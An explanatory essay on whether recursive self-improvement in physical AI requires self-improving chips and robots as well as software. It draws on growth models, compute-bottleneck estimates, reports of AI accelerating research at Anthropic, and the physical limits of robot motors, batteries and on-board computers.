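# Why full recursive self-improvement in physical AI would need self-improving hardware as well as software

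## What recursive self-improvement means for AI in the physical world

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves the systems or methods that produce AI, so that the improved AI does the next round better. Most writing on the subject concerns software, such as models that write code, run experiments and help to train their successors. Physical AI senses and acts in the material world through robots, vehicles or other machines. It depends as much on code as on manufactured hardware, such as the chips used to train a robot's model and the robot's own computer, motors and battery. This dependence is the basis for the argument that a self-improving loop in physical AI would have to include hardware. AI and machines would have to improve and build the chips and robots, as well as improve the programs that run on them.

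### Good's argument and what "recursive" adds

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

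Good's premise is about design. A machine that has designed a better machine still needs someone to build it, and Good did not say in that passage who would. He did say that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have since doubted that, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Yudkowsky recast the argument as one about reinvestment, in which a system uses its gains in intelligence to get more intelligence. The return on that reinvestment determines whether the rounds of improvement speed up or each adds less than the one before.

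Developers have long used one generation of AI models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In September, Fortune reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could carry out most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

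Companies disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any contribution AI makes to the next model, and others only for AI that does the whole job alone. Anthropic uses it in the stricter sense, for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and wrote that it had not reached that point.

Neither usage quite captures what makes improvement recursive, which is that the gain feeds into further improvement. Suppose a model writes software that sorts training videos for a robot, and the robot then folds shirts better. If the gain stops there, AI has helped produce a one-time improvement, however large. The process would become recursive if, for example, the robot's recorded movements helped train the next model, or the next model wrote better sorting software.

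How much of the work people still do is a separate question. Yang, interviewed in Der Spiegel (2026), denies that AI-written code amounts to genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which code the AI should improve and still have to check what it produces. Those are good reasons to deny that the loop is autonomous, but a loop with people in it can still be recursive, if weakly. Two sceptics, Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and Lambert (2026) in *Lossy self-improvement*, accept that AI already helps to improve itself. Naam doubts that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, and Lambert doubts that it leads to a sudden takeoff.

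At least one standard definition of recursive self-improvement includes hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies among the things that AI might improve for its successors, along with model architectures and search algorithms. They add two other routes to improvement, better data and a division of labour among many AI agents. All of these improvements are still information, which has to be put to use in making physical things. But they say that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips arbitrarily, and they expect such physical work to dampen the self-improvement loop.

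### What a physical AI system consists of

*Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a robot's technology into a "brain" and a "body". The brain is a trained model and the computers that support it. The model commonly takes camera images and an instruction in words as input and outputs movements.

The chip company NVIDIA (2024) describes three computers used for physical AI. One, in a data centre, trains the model. Another simulates a world in which the robot can practise without breaking anything. Simulation matters because recorded robot data are scarce, and physical movement has no equivalent of the internet text used to train language models. The third computer is inside the robot and has to process sensor readings and choose an action within milliseconds. It is limited to the power and cooling that a moving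 machine can carry, so a developer cannot simply put a data-centre system on board.

The body has a frame, motors and gears, a power supply and sensors. Robots differ a good deal here. A humanoid typically has 20 to 30 motors or more and a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, while a factory arm manages with six or seven motors and a fixed power supply. VerWey and NVIDIA name these companies among the suppliers:

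| Part | What it does | Some suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns images and instructions into movements | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence, Skild AI, AgiBot |
| Data-centre chips | Train the model and run simulations | NVIDIA, Alphabet (Google's parent company) |
| On-board computer | Runs the model inside the robot | NVIDIA; NXP for small control chips |
| Motors and gears | Move the joints | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco, Nidec |
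| Grippers | Hold and handle objects | SCHUNK, Schmalz |
| Battery | Powers mobile robots | CATL |
| Cameras | Supply images to the model | Sony |
| Complete factory arms | Weld, lift and assemble | ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa, KUKA |
| Complete humanoids | Mostly trials and early deployments | Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Figure AI, Unitree, UBTECH |

No single country makes all of these parts. The motors and gears in the table come from Japanese firms, the grippers from German ones and the batteries from China. VerWey reports that Harmonic Drive Systems alone holds 80% of the market for its kind of precision gear. Nearly all component makers also serve other industries, such as cars and aerospace, and will adapt a product for robots only if there is enough demand. Robot makers also have no standard parts list. A company that releases a better AI model for robots therefore improves only one part of the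 system, while the other parts improve at a pace set by other businesses.

VerWey sees signs of a feedback loop across the whole system. Better models make robots more useful, which attracts investment. The investment pays for more and better hardware, and the robots collect data that improve the models. People carry out most of these steps, and investors have to be willing to fund them.

AI does more of the work in a narrower loop. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) describes ENPIRE, software from NVIDIA researchers that runs physical robots through the kind of autonomous experiments AI agents already carry out on computers. Clark calls it a crude self-improvement loop, but people designed and built the robots.

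### The loops and how they connect

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides the process of making AI into three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, including methods for adjusting a model after its main training. This produces better AI on the same chips, and that AI continues the work. In the full version of the loop, AI would do all the research and engineering at a leading AI company.

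In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design of chips and the processes that make them. Forethought's central example is AI automating all the mental work in research and development at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the key manufacturing machines. This would get more computing power from each chip without adding factories. More capable models can then be trained on those chips and work on the next design.

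In the chip production loop, AI and robots would mine and transport the raw materials for more chips, and build and run the factories that make them. Unlike the other two loops, this one needs machines that can do manual work, so it both depends on progress in physical AI and leads to more of it.

Full recursive self-improvement in physical AI would also require building robots, because more chips don't supply physical parts such as arms. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* examines the loop in which robots make more robots. Forethought expects this loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in which AI makes better AI, partly because robot technology has improved more slowly than chips and algorithms.

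The loops reinforce one another. A better training method produces a more capable model, which can help design a chip. Once factories have made that chip in quantity, AI companies can run more copies of the model and larger experiments, some of which lead to better training methods. The same models can control robots and help design new ones. Robots that can do construction and factory work increase the supply of both chips and robots.

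Researchers measure gains from software and chips together as effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company doubles its stock of equally good chips and its software comes to need only a third of the computing for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. Genewein and colleagues treat an efficiency gain as equivalent to buying more chips. The measure is useful for estimating how far better software can substitute for missing hardware, but it doesn't cover a robot's body. More effective compute may train a model that makes better use of a robot's motors and battery, but it adds no force to the motors and no charge to the battery. Genewein and colleagues exclude forecasts about general robotics.

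The feedback loop is fastest for software, slower for chip technology and slowest for chip production. A software improvement requires training a new model, or only repeating the adjustments made after the main training. A new chip technology has to be introduced into existing factories, which then need time to produce a stock of chips, and expanding production requires building new factories. Forethought expects automation to arrive in the same order. AI companies can observe their own software work and generate the data needed to automate it, but much chipmaking knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and hardware experiments must be done in the physical world.

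### Two readings of the claim that hardware is needed

The claim that full recursive self-improvement needs self-improving hardware can mean two different things, one of which is true by definition. If "full" describes a loop in which AI and machines improve and produce every input that limits the next round, then a loop that depends on chips from factories run by people is not full, however fast it goes. But the claim in this sense doesn't help predict how far AI will get.

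The meaning of "full" is not settled. Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI that builds its own successors, and expects that the pace would then depend on how much computing was available and how quickly the AI found more efficient methods. By that definition, the loop counts as full even if the chips come from outside it.

The other version is a forecast that progress would slow or stall without more and better hardware. It can be tested and may be wrong. Large, continuing efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips would count against it, and so would robots that kept learning new kinds of work with the same hands and motors. The forecast would be more credible if software research stalled until new chips arrived, or if better models stopped helping robots that could not sense by touch what they were holding.

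Forethought thinks that self-improvement in software alone might be enough for rapid and accelerating progress. Anthropic allows that the pace of chip fabrication, rather than intelligence, could become the constraint, but it places this in a scenario of stalled progress that it considers unlikely. Both write mainly about AI that works on computers. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, however, warns against assuming that robots would improve at the same rate. A developer can test an automated AI researcher entirely within a computer, whereas a new method for robots needs expensive trials in the real world.

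Even if the forecast is right, it implies a need for *self-improving* hardware only if human designers and builders would be too slow to keep up with the AI they were supplying. Otherwise, progress might depend on a steady supply of better chips and robots that people and companies go on providing, as they do now.

People's continuing role also raises the question of what the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio (2026) argues sceptically in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each automated loop replaces human judgement with some signal and is only as good as that signal. Salvaggio cites a mid-2026 experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents could engineer the set-up of an experiment but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. This is evidence only about the models of that summer and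 about one part of research, choosing a direction, which Anthropic also identifies as the part where people still have the advantage.

Genewein and colleagues anticipate the objection by saying that they use "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process of improvement acts on itself, with no philosophical implications. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what counts as part of the process. Counting only one model leaves out nearly everything the model depends on, while counting the whole economy includes the chipmakers, the robot makers and all their staff. By that broader standard, computers have been improving themselves ever since engineers first used them to design circuits. It is more useful to ask which steps people still carry out, and whether those steps determine how fast improvement happens.

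## How far software can improve itself on fixed chips

If an AI company stopped adding chips once its models could do all of its research, the models could still keep improving their own software. Each improvement would let the same chips do more research, but the next would take more work because the easiest ideas would be used first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and economists' models of research can be used to compare them.

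### The growth model

Let S stand for software efficiency. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable model. A gain in capability or thinking speed also counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the copies would. Let R stand for research input, the effective amount of work that goes into improving software. The model is then:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

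Here a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress gets when research input rises. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problem duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, a sixteenfold rise in S halves a given research team's rate of progress.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed chips, R is proportional to S, since doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Putting S in place of R combines the two powers:

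growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises along with S and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. In the model, when research input grows steadily for a long time, S grows in proportion to R^r. So r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives a rough value for r.

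Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months. If each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, two AIs need three months to write the next six, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen after that. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so this is a "fizzle", with r at about 0.63.

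If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. Two AIs then write the next three papers in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ..., add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. That can't happen, because a given chip can only do so much, so r has to fall in any realistic forecast as software approaches that limit.

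Software progress can be fast for a while even if it is slowing down. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the fifth takes about five days.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from image recognition. The research group Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency between 2012 and 2022 with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

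None of these fields is research on large language models, and in all of them researchers had more and more computing to work with. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore starts from 1.4 and makes a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
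| Further gains come after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030, as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Two of the adjustments are for fixed chips, and together they cut r from 4 to 1.7. So even Forethought, which takes the software loop seriously, estimates that holding hardware constant removes more than half of the returns. The final figure is only slightly above 1. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Most of the adjustments rest on judgement, and a modest change to any one of them could push the median below 1.

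Researchers also dispute the correction for larger hardware. Many algorithms are scale-dependent, which means they help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The extrapolated advantage was 91 times at the scale used when researchers introduced it in 2017. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore came from using them on more chips, and that part would not happen if the chips were fixed.

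Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, agrees with the reasoning but thinks the effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a company that trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing it used in 2025. To match that model, the company's 2025 algorithms would have needed about three times as much computing as it used. Had the company tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it would have measured a gain of 2.5 times. The difference is modest because only a year of hardware growth separates the two models. It would be much larger for an algorithm measured after computing had grown a thousandfold since its discovery. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

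The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model shows how hard it is to separate the effects of algorithms from those of scale. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, but Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that it trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Much of the saving came from better algorithms, but the ones that helped most were the kind that work best at large scale.

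### How much progress might fit into a year

To turn r into a forecast, Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that 900 times as much thinking goes into research. Forethought uses surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model to estimate that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The gain is far smaller than 900-fold because the same chips have to run all the experiments and so many researchers get in one another's way.

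Forethought then simulated the software loop, with r falling steadily as software approached its limits. It found about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software and half to more computing, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, three years of progress would multiply effective compute by about a thousand.

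Much of that forecast depends on the initial jump to eight times the old pace of software progress. With the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and the acceleration soon ends as r falls. But a company that kept up the eightfold pace for a year would make eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of progress overall. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 could therefore still expect a year of rapid progress, so doubting the eightfold jump is a stronger reason to reject the forecast.

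Training time is another obstacle, since each new generation of leading models can take months to train and can't start work until training ends. Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. Forethought concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. It calls its analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and notes that weaker AI will probably find many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, leaving less for later systems to gain.

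### The computing bottleneck

The argument so far covers mainly the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the chips stay the same, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be the work of researchers, whether people or AI, and K the computing available for experiments. Research input Y, which takes the place of R in the growth model, is:

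Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, gives the importance of computing. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other, and so depends on ρ (rho). Extra researchers can make up for missing chips if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input limits total output if it is below 1.

To see how, set K = 1 and α = 0.5 and let L grow without end. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the computing term remains. Y then approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which is the same as 2^(−1/ρ). If L also starts at 1, then Y starts at 1 too, so the limit gives the largest possible increase:

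| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible Y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 or above | 1 or more | no limit |

An endless supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double research input if ρ were −1, but would raise it 32-fold if ρ were −0.2. The result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured well. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts economists' estimates for other industries between −1.2 and −0.15. Critics at Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, research input could rise at most about 6-fold.

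Forethought's forecast uses ρ = 0, where the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α) and Y has no upper limit. Because computing stays fixed, only part of each gain in S carries over to research input, and the returns become r = (1−α)λ/β. Forethought's median values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give the 1.2 in its estimate. The forecast of three years' progress in one year therefore allows for scarce computing, but not for a hard limit.

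A limit on research input would slow software progress without stopping it. Once Y reaches its highest value, the growth rate in the model becomes a constant times S^(−β), which falls as S rises but never reaches zero. Each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 19% longer if β is 0.25. At that value, if the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about two years and make software a thousand times as efficient. The next ten would take almost twelve more years.

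More chips would change this, because the limit on Y rises in proportion to K. If researchers are so plentiful that computing is the only constraint, and the computing available for research keeps doubling at regular intervals, software efficiency settles into steady exponential growth, doubling λ/β times for every doubling of computing. In this version of the model, the supply of chips sets the long-run pace of progress in software as well as hardware. This is probably the strongest argument that self-improvement needs better hardware, but it holds only if ρ is negative.

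Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion about the length of task that AI can complete. Both that length and the computing used in training grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and in their model task length has to grow in proportion to training computing. However, they assume that investment in computing drives progress in algorithms, which rules out a software-only explosion. Their result shows what a slowdown in chips would do if that assumption is right, but it isn't independent evidence for the assumption.

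### An attempt to measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They first worked out the conditions for an explosion on fixed chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that λ must exceed β. If it is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

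The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in various years between 2014 and 2024. The method uses companies' responses to prices to estimate the elasticity. A company that wants research done as cheaply as possible will use more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The easier it is to substitute computing for staff, the larger this shift will be, so its size gives the elasticity.

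Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. If that estimate is right, extra researchers can readily substitute for chips, and a fixed supply of chips is only a weak bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing as the input with experiments close in size to the largest current models, which may be what researchers need. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as one would expect if staff can't replace them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that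 extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate treats raw computing as the right input. If that were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have made little difference, but it changed the answer completely. There are too few observations to settle how strong the bottleneck is, but the results show that the disagreement depends on whether AI research needs large experiments or just a lot of computing.

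### Replies to the bottleneck objection

Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so an increase in S raises both inputs to research. In the production function, doubling K and L together doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. The limit then disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again that λ/β is above 1.

This works only if experiments can stay small while the best models become more capable. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model's training run, an efficiency gain benefits both equally, and the number of useful experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. Forethought also notes that OpenAI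 predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing, which is some evidence that small experiments are informative.

The historical argument is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. But total computing grew enormously during that decade, and researchers could run many more experiments of moderate size. The record doesn't show how well they would have done with the same chips throughout.

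Davidson also questions whether estimates from manufacturing apply. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of workers to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many thousands. They also measure only the effect of more workers, but automated researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, possibly because companies find new ways of working that use more of the plentiful input. Automated researchers might make that adjustment in weeks.

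These are reasons to doubt the limits in the table, but they don't show that there is no limit. The long extrapolation is as much a problem for predictions of no bottleneck as for predictions of a severe one. Davidson cautiously concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress at least tenfold.

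Davidson argues that within that range, the exact value of ρ matters little until AI has increased research labour about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests that it matters earlier. If labour rises a thousandfold and α is 0.5, research input rises about 32-fold when ρ is 0 but only about tenfold when ρ is −0.2. Tenfold is still a large increase, which is consistent with his broader point that a bottleneck this strong would affect the later stages of an explosion more than its start. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

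### Losses within the loop

Friction could hold the loop back too, not just chips. Lambert, who develops language models, expects progress to look more linear than exponential because each round of improvement loses something. He thinks recursive self-improvement requires a loop that closes, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency, and that friction undermines all three.

Lambert's main example is that AI agents are good at improving one measurable quantity, such as a model's error on a test set. Building a leading model means improving many things at once, and people don't always find a model with a better score more useful. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without making the model worse at other things. He also expects that adding agents to a problem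 will produce more repetition.

In the growth model, repetition among agents means a low λ, and the growing complexity of models means a high β. Lambert is therefore partly arguing that r is below 1, though he doesn't estimate it. He also challenges the assumption that AI could do all of the research. If AI speeds up only the measurable parts, people have to do the rest, and the number of researchers doesn't grow with S. Lambert wrote in March 2026, and by the end of the year there was better evidence on how much AI was speeding up research.

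### Evidence from Anthropic in late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

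The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Not every acceleration in AI comes from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

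If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If labour and computing matter equally and ρ is 0, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

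Other estimates had been lower. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised the overall pace of AI progress by only 15–20%, because engineering is only part of research and research is only part of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, which is well below METR's finding.

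Anthropic's acceleration also bears on the production function. If AI labour alone had made algorithms improve two and a half times as fast, with no extra computing for experiments, that would rule out a limit of 2, and so a ρ of −1. But Anthropic was not working with fixed chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing. METR had excluded growth in *training* computing as the explanation, but that is separate from the computing used for experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in experimental computing, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

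AI assistance and extra chips arrived together at Anthropic, and each probably made the other more valuable, so the acceleration there is not an example of the software loop running alone. Even people who think an intelligence explosion is near see limiting research computing as a way to slow it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion by about a year but not prevent it.

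In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the most capable at the time, and outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. Much better models evidently don't always need much larger training runs. But Kaplan also thought that computing might still be the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true if companies find better algorithms by running many experiments, and then need only moderate computing to train the model that uses them.

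Forecasters still disagree about how far an explosion on fixed chips could go. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that it would last beyond about a tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Forethought forecasts that it would probably continue through at least several successive tenfold gains. The acceleration at Anthropic can't show which view is right, because AI is not yet doing all of the research there and the company's computing supply is still growing.

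## What limits a robot that improves only its software

An AI model that does research on a computer has one main piece of fixed hardware, its supply of chips, but a robot has several. Its motors can exert only so much force, its battery runs down, and its on-board computer can run only models up to a certain size. Some of its experiments must also happen in the real world, where picking up a cup takes a few seconds however good the software is. Better software can get around only some of these limits.

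### Telling software limits from body limits

One useful test is to have a person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can do the job through the robot's own cameras and motors, the body is good enough and the control software falls short. If the person fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the remote controls or in video delay.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thinks software is the bigger problem at the moment. In an August 2026 speech reported by the business outlet 第一财经 (2026) in *宇树上市后首次演讲，王兴兴谈“让机器人自己写代码进化”*, he said a trained model could succeed almost every time in a fixed setting, but its success rate fell badly after a slight change to the objects or the surroundings. The motors are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the drop. Wang's goal is a robot that can complete about 80% of tasks in 80%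 of unfamiliar places when someone tells it what to do. He thought this might take two or three years, or as long as five to ten. Wang sells robot bodies, so he has some incentive to consider them adequate, but he also said Unitree was probably investing more money and staff in AI models than in any other single area.

Motor force is the clearest limit of the body. Unitree rates each arm of its G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms, for a maximum load of about 2 kilograms. Holding 2 kilograms half a metre from the shoulder takes about 10 newton-metres of torque, on top of the torque that holds up the arm itself. Torque is force times distance, so holding the load at a quarter of a metre halves the torque needed for the load. Software that keeps loads close to the body and uses both arms can help the robot lift more with the same motors, but it won't enable a G1 to carry 50-kilogram sacks.

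Better software can also make a robot run somewhat longer on a charge. The G1 runs for only about two hours. A humanoid that has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and draws 500 watts on average runs for four hours, and it would run for five if better control cut the draw by a fifth. Further savings get harder because the computer and the motors that keep the robot upright still need power.

Touch is harder to classify, because software can sometimes infer what a missing sensor would have measured. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents improved the control programs of real robots and could read the torque of the gripper's motor as a substitute for touch. This signal was crucial for detecting when an object was slipping and for controlling the grip. But one torque reading can't show where on the finger an object is pressing or which way it is starting to turn, so the robot needs a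 better sensor for tasks that depend on such details.

Wear is a particular problem for a robot that learns by trial and error, since every trial uses up some of the life of its gears, cables and grippers. In ENPIRE, a cap on the gripping force made misaligned attempts stall harmlessly instead of breaking something. Software can slow wear this way, but it can't mend a worn gear, and it may have to relearn how to control a joint that has become loose.

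### What the on-board computer can run

A robot's model has to choose new movements many times a second. Each time, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, from memory. When the model serves only one robot, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 7 gigabytes of weights, read in full each time, needs a memory bandwidth of 70 gigabytes per second (GB/s) at ten times a second and 210 GB/s at thirty.

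NVIDIA's published specifications show what this means for two of its robot computers and for the desktop graphics card that Xiao and colleagues used in ENPIRE:

| Computer | Memory bandwidth | Most full readings of 7 GB per second | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 205 GB/s | 29 | 60 W |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 39 | 130 W |
| GeForce RTX 5090 (desktop card) | 1,792 GB/s | 256 | 575 W |

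All three can easily handle ten readings a second. Thirty would slightly exceed the Orin's bandwidth and use 77% of the Thor's. That leaves the Thor little margin, because programs rarely reach the full published bandwidth and the cameras and other software need a share of it. The desktop card has bandwidth to spare, but at full power it would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in three and a half hours even if the robot stood still.

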